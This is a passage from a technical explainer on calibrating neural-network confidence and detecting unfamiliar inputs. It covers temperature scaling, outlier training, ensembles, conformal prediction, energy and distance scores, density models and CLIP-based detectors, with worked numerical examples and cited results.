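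To choose T, developers run the trained classifier on labelled examples kept out of training and take the value that gives the lowest log loss. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier produces a gap of 4 between its logits for every held-out picture, which means 98.2% confidence, but is right about only 80% of them. The log loss is lowest when the confidence is also 80%, which requires a gap of 1.39, so T is 4 / 1.39, or about 2.9. Guo and colleagues found that this method was the simplest and fastest of the corrections they compared, and often the most effective.

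A single temperature can't correct every pattern of error. The forecaster described earlier gives an 80% chance of rain on half the days, when it rains 60% of the time, and 20% on the other half, when it rains 20% of the time. The best temperature changes these forecasts to 70% and 30%. Top-label confidence now matches accuracy, but both forecasts of rain are 10 percentage points too high, so the average gap between the forecast and the actual frequency of rain is still 0.10. Platt scaling, which multiplies the difference between two logits by one number and adds another, could change the forecasts to exactly 60% and 20%.

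The correction also depends on the held-out data, and photographs of cats and dogs contain no information about how to treat aeroplanes. The formula uses only the logits, so an aeroplane that produces a gap of 4 gets the same 80% confidence as a cat that does. Raising T further would lower the confidence for the aeroplane, but also for the cats. Hein and colleagues conclude that rescaling the outputs does not fix the runaway confidence that the ReLU theorem describes, and that the network itself has to change.

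Temperature scaling can also fail under milder shifts. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) fitted a temperature on clean images and then tested classifiers on images with added cloud. Calibration error on the cloudy images was essentially the same with the correction as without it, and slightly worse by the fourth level of cloud.

Hekler and colleagues found that corrections of this kind increased the calibration error of newer ImageNet classifiers even on a newly collected test set, which is a moderate shift. This is probably because those classifiers are underconfident. In the earlier example, a shift left such a model with 76% accuracy and 74% confidence, an error of two points. A temperature below 1 that corrected its confidence on familiar images from 77% to 86% might also raise its confidence on shifted images to 83%, increasing the error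 there to seven points.

### Training on outliers

Developers can instead train a network to be uncertain about examples that belong to none of its classes. The training loss then has two parts:

loss = average of −log p(correct label) on training images + λ × average penalty on outliers

The penalty is smallest when the network gives every label the same probability, and λ sets its weight. The methods differ mainly in where the outliers come from. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, takes them from existing collections of unrelated images.

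Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise, so that they would not have to guess which unrelated images a network might be given. They made the noise by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. The training reduced a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on such noise from 82.5% to 10%, the minimum for ten labels. But searching for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel could still raise the confidence to 98.5%.

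During training, their main method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), changes each noise image in 40 small steps to raise the network's confidence, then applies the penalty to the result. After this training, confidence on noise altered in the same way fell to 11%, and the error rate on ordinary test images did not rise.

The benefit carried over to some images that were not used in ACET training. Average confidence fell from 80% to 26% on photographs of house numbers, but hardly changed on photographs of classrooms and CIFAR-100 images, which look more like the training images. The theorem still applied. Hein and colleagues could always reach 99.9% confidence by multiplying random noise by a large enough factor, although the median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

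Tang and colleagues aim for outliers closer to real photographs. They compress each training image into a short list of numbers, then use optimal transport to divide a cloud of random points among these lists so that the total squared distance between the points and their assigned lists is as small as possible. Where neighbouring regions of the cloud belong to very different lists, they blend those lists and convert the result back into a picture. These pictures tend to mix traits of several classes, and they make up half of each training batch.

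The table gives the average confidence of CIFAR-10 networks after each kind of training, as Tang and colleagues measured it.

| Test images | Normal training | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal-transport samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84% | 82% | 56% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 82% | 81% | 65% |
| Classrooms | 77% | 65% | 69% | 30% |
| Textures | 86% | 79% | 68% | 49% |
| Uniform random noise | 87% | 10% | 26% | 10% |
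| Noise altered to raise confidence | 99% | 10% | 91% | 26% |
| *Error rate on CIFAR-10* | *5.8%* | *6.9%* | *6.8%* | *7.5%* |

ACET does best on altered noise, which it was trained on, and barely lowers confidence on photographs. Outlier exposure barely lowers confidence on altered noise. Training on the optimal-transport samples transfers most widely, since the network was not trained on any kind of image in the table, but its confidence on CIFAR-100 is still 65%. Transfer also varies between experiments. ACET cut confidence on house numbers by 54 points in the original study and by two points here, with a different network.

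For a network trained on CIFAR-100, all three methods raised the average confidence on CIFAR-10 photographs from 56% to between 62% and 65%. On ImageNet, the optimal-transport samples lowered the average confidence over five sets of unfamiliar photographs only from 44% to 38%.

With Tang and colleagues' method, the CIFAR-10 network made about 30% more mistakes than with normal training, and the ImageNet error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.4%, though they write that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. Their claim that calibration on familiar images stays close to normal is also doubtful. The calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. On ImageNet, they report an average confidence of 88.9% and an accuracy of 73.6%, so the error should be at least 0.15, but they give it as 0.027.

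### Deep ensembles and Bayesian networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. For each input, developers average the networks' probabilities and measure how much they differ. A Bayesian neural network works similarly, but represents its weights as a probability distribution. Developers start with a prior distribution, update it with the training data, and draw many sets of weights from the result. Calculating the updated distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so they approximate it.

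Both methods are meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the true labels and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog causes aleatoric uncertainty, which more training data would not remove. Uncertainty about an animal that was rare in the training data is epistemic, and more examples would reduce it.

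A measure called mutual information isolates the epistemic part:

MI = H(average of the members' probabilities) − average of H(each member's probabilities)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one label has probability 1 and largest when all labels are equally likely. If every member gives cat and dog 50% each, both terms are 0.69 and the mutual information is zero. If half the members give cat 99% and the other half give dog 99%, the average is still 50% each, but each member's entropy is only 0.06. The mutual information is then 0.64, because most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the members.

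An ensemble's members should disagree on unfamiliar inputs because training only forces them to agree where there are examples, and elsewhere their outputs depend partly on their random starting weights. This disagreement can limit the overconfidence described by the ReLU theorem. Far from the data, each of five members may be almost 100% confident, but if three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", the average confidence in "cat" is about 60%. If all five predict "cat", the average is still almost 100%.

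Ensemble members can agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Networks trained on the same photographs of sheep learn the same link between grass and sheep, so they are likely to agree on the wrong label for an empty hill. In the cyclone experiment of Sun and colleagues, five networks trained without strong storms all underestimated Hurricane Lee. The drift Kang and colleagues found towards the best constant answer can also hide epistemic uncertainty. If every member falls back to the same base rates, confidence is low, as it should be, but the mutual information is close to zero.

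Raina and Schmah's results show that mutual information can fail even when the combined prediction is useful. They trained networks on 5,000 digits and measured how often a random picture of clothing received a higher uncertainty score than a random digit. With entropy from one ordinary network, this happened 79% of the time. With a Bayesian network, from which they drew 500 sets of weights, it happened about 94% of the time for both entropy and mutual information. They also trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and used textures as the unfamiliar images. Entropy then scored 96% for an ordinary network and 97% for a Bayesian one, but mutual information scored only 56%, close to guessing. In that experiment, the prior was centred on weights already trained on ImageNet, which may have kept the sampled networks' predictions too similar.

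### Ensembles of weather forecasts

Weather forecasters usually want to know how errors in the starting state affect a forecast. They can perturb the starting states of AI models, as they do in physics-based ensembles, but *GenCast* (2023) points out that this doesn't fix the blurry output of models that give a single forecast. Generative models can instead start every run from the same state and vary only the random numbers.

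In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested how six AI models respond to tiny errors. They ran each model from five estimates of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021, after shrinking the differences between the estimates to a thousandth of their usual size. For GenCast, they used the same random numbers in all five runs, so only the starting states differed.

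In a physics-based model with a 2.5 km grid, the variance of the wind between runs grew by a factor of about 100,000 in 12 hours, mainly in areas of rain. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the differences between runs grew slowly from the start or shrank slightly. In GraphCast and GenCast, they grew faster, but as noise unrelated to rain. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, also produced such noise on graphics processors, but not on ordinary processors. The noise therefore probably came from rounding errors, and the resulting spread between runs contained no information about the weather.

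The failure matters most for questions about how far ahead weather can be forecast. In the physics-based model, reducing the initial error eventually stopped improving the forecasts, which became useless after 12 to 13 days. Results from Pangu-Weather and Aurora would suggest that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training data. The errors in the recorded atmospheric states are about a thousand times as large as the perturbations in the experiment, so the data can't show what such small differences lead to. Everyday forecasts also start with these larger errors, and the researchers see no sign that the failure makes those forecasts worse. They don't rule out that it matters in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over a continent.

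Ensembles with a normal amount of spread behave more realistically. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared 50 runs of GenCast, FourCastNet 3, the probabilistic version of AIFS and a probabilistic NeuralGCM with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At scales of about 4,000 km and more, the spread of the AI ensembles grew about as fast as that of the physics-based one. At about 400 km, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the expected variance and remained below the expected level. The study used the same starting date as Selz and Craig, so neither study shows how much the behaviour varies with the weather.

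In *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) analysed GenCast's forecasts for all of 2021 and found that much of their fine structure resembled random noise. This resemblance begins at scales below about 400 km, according to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of the study. At those scales, GenCast gains energy as a forecast continues, whereas physics-based models lose it. The rotating and diverging parts of GenCast's wind also become equally strong, as they would in random noise. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in several versions of GenCast and in the probabilistic AIFS.

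Both models draw a separate random number for each grid point, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a cause of the build-up of energy at small scales. FourCastNet 3, which uses random patterns that vary smoothly from place to place, did not show the same build-up, though it had other faults. The two studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Chen and colleagues found a realistic total amount of small-scale energy in GenCast at a lower altitude and on a one-degree grid.

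GenCast still does well on the usual forecast scores, so its noise doesn't invalidate its predictions of large weather systems. But if two runs differ only in noise-like detail, that difference is poor evidence of where the forecast is likely to be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one label with a probability. The set contains the correct label with a chosen frequency, such as 80%. The method works with any model, and the guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

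The standard procedure for a classifier has four steps:

1. Take n labelled examples that the model was not trained on.
2. Give each example the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th lowest score.
4. For a new input, output every label whose own score, 1 − p, is at most q.

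Suppose nine held-out pictures have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, and the acceptable miss rate is 20%. Then k is 8 and q is the eighth score, 0.70, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a new picture 55% for sheep, 35% for dog and 10% for cat, the set contains sheep and dog. If it gives sheep 93%, the set contains only sheep.

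The guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The score of the new picture's correct label is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set includes the correct label.

For a forecast of an amount, the score can be the size of the error. If the eighth-smallest of nine past temperature errors is 3.1°C, a forecast of 20°C becomes a range from 16.9°C to 23.1°C, again with a guaranteed probability of at least 80% that the range contains the actual temperature.

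Conformal prediction can correct the stated confidence of a forecaster who has no information. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, but the forecaster announces a 95% chance of rain every day. Dry days, which the forecaster gave a 5% chance, have a score of 0.95. With a miss rate of 10% and many past days, the cutoff q is also 0.95, so the method always predicts "rain or dry". This prediction is useless for planning, but it accurately reflects the lack of evidence.

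The guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, not to each kind of input. Forecast temperature ranges could contain the actual temperature on 96% of calm days and only 36% of stormy days, and still reach 90% overall if one day in ten is stormy.

A shift can break even the average guarantee. One example is the network that used only scenery to tag sheep and gave 95% to every hillside. With the original 1,000 photographs as held-out data and a target miss rate of 10%, the procedure outputs "sheep" for every hillside and "no sheep" for everything else. This is right for 99% of those photographs, but for only 61.5% of the hikers' photographs, which include 380 empty hillsides. The change can't be detected from the output, because each set still contains a single label. When a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an aeroplane, no set can contain the correct label.

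If only the mix of inputs has changed, developers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to held-out examples of the kinds that have become more common. They need to know how much the frequency of each kind has changed, and the held-out data must include every kind that can occur.

Time series are rarely exchangeable, since seasons change and models become outdated. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the miss rate after each outcome:

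αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to build today's range, and γ sets how fast that rate adjusts. errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.018, which makes the next range wider. Each success raises it by 0.002, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

Adding up these changes over T days gives an average miss rate of α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), where αₜ₊₁ is now the value after day T. αₜ can't move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, because at 0 the range becomes unlimited and misses stop. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the weather does.

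This guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so the ranges can miss every day of an unprecedented heatwave and make up for it by being too wide in the following weeks. For forecasts ten days ahead, the correction also comes ten days late. If the thermometer sticks at 20°C, the method will narrow its ranges around 20°C, because they keep containing the recorded value.

### Comparisons under real shifts

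In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest recent comparison of methods that correct probabilities. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including reading chest X-rays and mammograms and identifying animals in camera-trap pictures. Most of the dataset shifts were realistic, such as a new scanner, a different group of patients or a new location. The study did not include conformal prediction.

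Ensembles improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever other corrections the researchers used. Starting from a foundation model (a network already trained on a large general collection of images) instead of random weights did too, and combining the two gave the best results overall. Methods designed specifically for shifts, such as choosing a separate temperature for each image, were not reliably better than simple ones.

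For a single model, the most effective change was to add a few unrelated pictures (photographs of textures) to the held-out data used to fit the correction. This probably works because the model is confident about some textures, so the fitted correction has to lower confidence more. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar images.

In ensembles, adding textures made this trade-off worse. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend correcting each member's confidence on ordinary held-out data and then averaging the members' predictions. A simple example suggests why this helps under shift. Suppose three members choose between two labels, each is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their averaged prediction is right about 90% of the time, but its average confidence is only about 70%. Accuracy can therefore fall somewhat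 before the ensemble becomes overconfident. The effect is smaller in practice because real members share many errors, and the study cites earlier work in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members.

Ensembles helped less on the cloudy images in *Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models*, and large errors remained. The ensemble members were separate small classifiers, and if they all used the features of one foundation model, they would have shared its mistakes. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which bases its uncertainty on similarity to known examples, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. The study concludes that developers can't reliably add calibration under shift afterwards with these methods, and must measure it and design for it.

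The best choice therefore depends on how stable the inputs are. A hospital that keeps the same scanner and similar patients can use temperature scaling and check it regularly on recent cases. For a system that will face new scanners or locations, an ensemble of fine-tuned foundation models works better, with each model's confidence corrected before averaging, but it requires several times as much computation.

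## Methods that detect unfamiliar inputs

A detector compares each input's score, S(x), with a threshold λ. In most methods, a higher score means a more familiar input, and the rule is

accept x if S(x) ≥ λ, otherwise reject it

Developers can set the threshold λ using familiar inputs alone. They might run the detector on 1,000 new photographs from the same population as the training data, sort the scores, and choose λ so that 950 photographs pass. The detector will then wrongly reject about 5% of familiar inputs, but this method doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts.

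Researchers use separate test images to measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector wrongly accepts. If 300 of 1,000 unfamiliar images pass, this false positive rate is 30%. Researchers call it FPR95 when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Another common measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.

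Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning developers add them to a finished network without retraining it. The methods differ mainly in which of the network's numbers they use.

### Scores from the logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax probability, while warning that this probability is misleading as a measure of confidence on its own. Two later scores skip the softmax and use the logits directly:

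- maximum softmax probability: S(x) = maxₖ pₖ
- maximum logit: S(x) = maxₖ zₖ
- energy score: S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The table compares them for two pairs of logits with the same gap.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 | 99.75% | 6 | 6.002 |
| −8 and −14 | 99.75% | −8 | −7.998 |

Unlike the softmax probability, either of the other scores can separate the two inputs. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that the maximum logit did better than earlier methods on tasks with large images and hundreds of classes.

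Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced the energy score. The name comes from physics, and energy itself is the negative of the score, so familiar inputs have low energy. The three scores are related by

log(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit − energy score

The log of the top softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The negative energy score is the log-sum-exp term alone. In their example, a familiar CIFAR-10 photograph and an unfamiliar house number received softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

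An ordinary classifier is unlikely to produce logits as low as −8 and −14 for the same input. Each training example pushes the correct label's logit up and the others down by the same total amount, so the average logit tends to stay near its starting value. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits. If a two-label classifier's logits always added up to zero, all three scores would rank inputs in the same order.

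With more labels, softmax probability and energy can rank inputs differently even when the average logit is fixed. Suppose a picture of a cat beside a dog gives logits of 4, 4 and −8 for cat, dog and sheep, and a strange object gives 3, −1.5 and −1.5. The highest softmax probability is 50% for the first picture and 98% for the second, which wrongly ranks the strange object as more familiar. The energy scores are 4.7 and 3.0, which correctly rank the cat and dog as more familiar. Using energy therefore addresses part of the objection by Li and colleagues that doubt about the label is not a sign of an unfamiliar input.

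*Revisiting Logit Distributions* proposes a different score, LogitGap, the average gap between the top logit and all the others. It relies on the finding that unfamiliar images tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the remaining labels. Like the softmax, LogitGap uses only differences between logits, so it is 6 for both rows of the table.

Some labels also have higher logits than others on average. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each label's average logit on familiar images before computing the energy score. If "dog" averages 5 and "lynx" averages 1, a logit of 5 becomes 0 for "dog" and 4 for "lynx", so only the "lynx" logit is evidence that the image is familiar.

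Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on six sets of unfamiliar images and found that replacing the softmax probability with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, which means much of the benefit was near the chosen threshold. The advantage depends on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 ImageNet networks and found an average FPR95 of 53.0% for the energy score, 52.7% for the softmax probability and 49.0% for the maximum logit.

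Developers who can retrain the network can widen the difference in energy between familiar images and outliers. Liu and colleagues did this with a form of outlier exposure that penalises low energy scores on familiar images and high scores on outliers. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's FPR95 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure.

### Distances between features

A detector can also compare an input's features with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis method treats each class as a cloud of points around its average. If φ(x) is the list of features, μₖ the average for class k, and C the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together, then

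dₖ(x) = (φ(x) − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μₖ)

S(x) = −minₖ dₖ(x)

The score is therefore high if the input is close to at least one class. The same matrix C serves for all classes.

Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier has two features, one for pointed outlines and one for long muzzles. The averages are (6, 2) for cats and (2, 6) for dogs. Each feature has a variance of 1 within a class, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, because both are stronger when the animal fills more of the picture. For an image that differs from a class average by a in the first feature and b in the second, the formula becomes

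d = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

An image with features (8, 4) differs from the cat average by (2, 2), so its distance is 1.6 / 0.36, or 4.4. An image with features (8, 0) differs by (2, −2), so its distance is 14.4 / 0.36, or 40. The dog average is much further away in both cases. Both images are the same straight-line distance from the cat average, but the second has a combination of features that cats almost never have.

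If the features of each class follow a bell curve, 95% of familiar images have a distance below 6.0, so a threshold of 6.0 accepts the first image and rejects the second. But if the classifier's logits equal the two features, it is more confident about the rejected image, labeling the first "cat" with 98.2% confidence and the second with 99.97%.

Real features often violate the method's assumptions. Müller and Hein found that the length of the feature vector, ‖φ(x)‖, varied much more between and within classes than a shared bell curve allows. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. An image 4 units from the tighter class's average is four standard deviations away by that class's own variance. With the shared variance, its squared distance is 16 / 5, or 3.2, which is only about 1.8 standard deviations.

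In many networks, images with short feature vectors received small distances whether or not they were familiar. Black and single-colour images produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the detector often accepted them as familiar.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature list by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances:

φ̂(x) = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

The distances then depend only on the relative sizes of the features. This change lowered the average FPR95 over the 44 networks from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped in all but three. Müller and Hein also tested detectors on 17 sets of simple artificial images, and counted a failure when a detector accepted at least 10% of a set. For three networks, the original method failed on 5, 10 and 14 of the sets, while the new one failed on none.

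Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, add the variance of the distances to all the classes. Their score, VarRatio, is higher for less familiar inputs:

VarRatio(x) = log minₖ dₖ(x) − log Varₖ dₖ(x)

An image with distances of 4, 30 and 50 to three classes gets a VarRatio score of −4.5. An image with distances of 20, 24 and 28 gets 0.6, because it is not close to any class and is about equally far from all of them. VarRatio has no constant to tune, and it did better than Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

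Nearest-neighbour detection stores the features of the training images. A new image's score is the negative of the distance from its features to the k-th closest stored features, so a higher score means a more familiar image. The method does not assume that features follow a bell curve. If the features of a class form a ring, the Mahalanobis method gives its highest score to the empty centre, because that is the average. The nearest-neighbour method scores the centre lower than the ring because there are no training images there.

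The main drawback of the nearest-neighbour method is storage. With 1,024 features for each of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, it must keep about 1.3 billion numbers, whereas the Mahalanobis method needs about 2 million for the 1,000 class averages and the covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour method is more flexible, but it was not more accurate in Müller and Hein's tests, where its average FPR95 was 48.9%.

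In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the training images of each class into clusters and recording the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. For a new image, they count how many features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class.

Ranges are compact and easy to update, but they ignore how features vary together. If the cats in one cluster have outline values from 3 to 9 and muzzle values from 0 to 5, the strange image with features (8, 0) falls inside both ranges. More, smaller clusters reduce this problem.

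### Trimmed activations and unused directions

Some unfamiliar images get high logits because a few features take extreme values. *FodFoM* (2024) describes ReAct, which caps every feature at a value c before computing the energy score. Suppose a logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features 2, 2 and 2 gets a logit of 6, while an unfamiliar one with features 9, 0 and 0 gets 9. With c = 3, the familiar image's logit stays at 6 and the unfamiliar one's falls to 3.

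*Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) uses information that convolutional networks discard just before the final layer. These networks compute each feature by averaging one channel, a grid of responses to one pattern at different places in the picture. A channel with responses of 0, 0, 0 and 8 has the same average as one with 2, 2, 2 and 2, but its maximum is four times as large. Catalyst takes the average, maximum or standard deviation of each channel, limits extreme values, adds the results across channels, and multiplies the original score by the total.

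On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, Hassan and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 57.5% for the energy score, 30.8% with ReAct, and 17.0% with ReAct and Catalyst together. Catalyst helped much less when the unfamiliar images resembled the training images, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10.

ReAct does not work equally well on all networks. Müller and Hein also tested a ResNet-50, where ReAct raised FPR95 from 95.9% to 99.4%. They used different test images and probably a differently trained version of the network. Trimming large feature values removes useful evidence if familiar and unfamiliar images both have them, or if those values contain the information that distinguishes the images. Developers therefore need to test ReAct on their own network.

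Another approach measures how much of an input's features lies outside the main directions in which the training images' features vary. There are usually a limited number of these directions, and principal component analysis, a standard method, can find them. In the cat-and-dog example, the two features rise and fall together, so the main direction within a class is (1, 1). The difference (2, 2) lies entirely along this direction and leaves a remainder of zero, while (2, −2) is perpendicular to it and leaves a remainder of 2.8.

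A method called ViM multiplies the length of this remainder by a constant and uses the result as the logit for an extra label that in effect means "none of these". If the original logits are 6 and 0 and the extra one is 7, the softmax gives 73% to "none of these". ViM therefore combines the classifier's evidence for its labels with a measure of what the classifier's usual features do not explain. Its average FPR95 on the 44 networks was 41.9%, about the same as the original Mahalanobis method's.

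### Density models

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of p(x), the probability of the image itself, might help with fooling images. A density model estimates p(x) directly from unlabelled images, and the obvious way to use it as a detector is to reject images with a low estimated density.

One type, the normalizing flow, learns a reversible function f that turns each picture x into a list of numbers z with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. The density of the picture is then

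log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x. Training adjusts f to raise the density of the training pictures.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that deep generative models can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. They trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 dimensions, so the model assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

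A flow trained on clothing also assigned higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing, and two other types of density model had the same problem. It did not occur in reverse, as a flow trained on house numbers assigned lower density to CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. Images of a single constant colour received the highest density (0.589 bits), so this detector would accept a blank image as an excellent match to the training data.

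Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. For training data with variance s² and other data with variance t² around the same average, the difference in average log density is approximately

½ × (curvature of log p) × (t² − s²)

A bell curve with a variance of 1 has a log density with a curvature of −1. Data with a variance of 0.25 get an average log density that is ½ × (−1) × (0.25 − 1), or 0.375, higher than that of the training data. This small difference in each dimension adds up to a very large one over thousands of pixels. The researchers could raise the likelihood of photographs by reducing their contrast, which is consistent with this explanation. They call the approximation crude, and the full analysis covers only flows that stretch space by the same amount everywhere.

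Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn how neighbouring pixels are related rather than what the picture shows. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in both photographs and pictures of house numbers, and the smoother a picture is, the easier its pixels are to predict from their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues improved detection by changing the network's layers so that it had to rely more on the picture's content.

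Neither account explains why a flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, although it assigns them higher likelihoods. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a region can have high density but little probability if it is small enough. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over an interval of length 1 and the other 0.1% over a separate interval of length 0.0001. The density in the smaller interval is 10, about ten times that in the larger one, but only one sample in a thousand will come from it.

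They argue that simple pictures lie in such regions because these pictures can vary in fewer independent ways. To detect these pictures, they estimate the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions of variation the model has around a picture. For a flow, this is the number of directions in which a small change to z noticeably changes the picture. The detector accepts a picture only if both its density and its local intrinsic dimension are high.

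For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 6.3% to 93.6%. Simply reversing the original detector, so that it rejected high densities, would have achieved 93.7%. But the reversed detector would fail for the flow trained on house numbers, for which the original detector scored 98.7% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The new method matched that score, so it worked whichever of the two datasets the flow was trained on. On photographs of faces, the CIFAR-10 flow's AUROC rose only from 39.1% to 65.5%. These scores also use the best pair of thresholds for each test, which developers could not identify without examples of the unfamiliar pictures.

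Researchers have proposed several other repairs:

- subtract the likelihood given by a second model trained on distorted pictures, which cancels the part that comes from general image properties;
- correct the likelihood for how easily an ordinary compression program can shrink the picture;
- add noise to the picture, have a diffusion model reconstruct it, and measure the error.

Kamkari and colleagues found that both corrections to the likelihood did worse than the plain likelihood when a flow was trained on simple pictures. For the flow trained on house numbers, the second-model correction lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs to 30.2%, and the compression correction lowered it to 77.1%. Reconstruction with a diffusion model did much better, at 98.4%. These methods do not establish what causes the problem, and *Resultant* (2024) describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved.

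### Image-text models

CLIP turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that it can compare. To use it as a detector, developers write a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep" for each known class and measure how similar the picture is to each phrase. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies the softmax to these similarities and uses the largest result as the score:

S(x) = maxₖ exp(cos(I(x), Tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(I(x), Tⱼ)/τ)

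I(x) is the list of numbers CLIP produces for the picture, and Tₖ is the list it produces for the name of class k. The cosine (cos) ranges from −1 to 1, and τ is a temperature. This method needs no training on the known classes, so developers can change the list of class names at any time.

MCM has the weakness of every softmax score. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 give the same result as 0.20 and 0.10, although the second picture matches both names less well. One remedy is to add the names of many unrelated things and compute the share that goes to the known names:

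S(x) = Σ_known exp(cos/τ) / (Σ_known exp(cos/τ) + Σ_unrelated exp(cos/τ))

Suppose a picture of an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat", 0.18 to "dog" and 0.30 to "aeroplane", with τ = 0.01. If the list contains only "cat" and "dog", MCM gives the picture a score of 88%. Adding "aeroplane" to the list as an unrelated name reduces the combined share of the known names to about 0.005%.

The unrelated names must cover the unfamiliar inputs that the model receives. They do not have to be exact, since the aeroplane might also match "vehicle", but random noise or an unusual medical scan may not match any of them. If a name is too close to a known class, as "kitten" is to "cat", the detector would reject real cats.

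These detectors test whether a picture matches the listed names, not whether it resembles CLIP's training data. CLIP can recognise an aeroplane as neither a cat nor a dog because it has probably learned from many captioned pictures of aeroplanes. Good results on everyday objects are therefore weaker evidence about objects absent from that data. Li, Ling and colleagues found that CLIP can score a false label that suits the background higher than a true one that doesn't, so the method also won't catch false labels of this kind.

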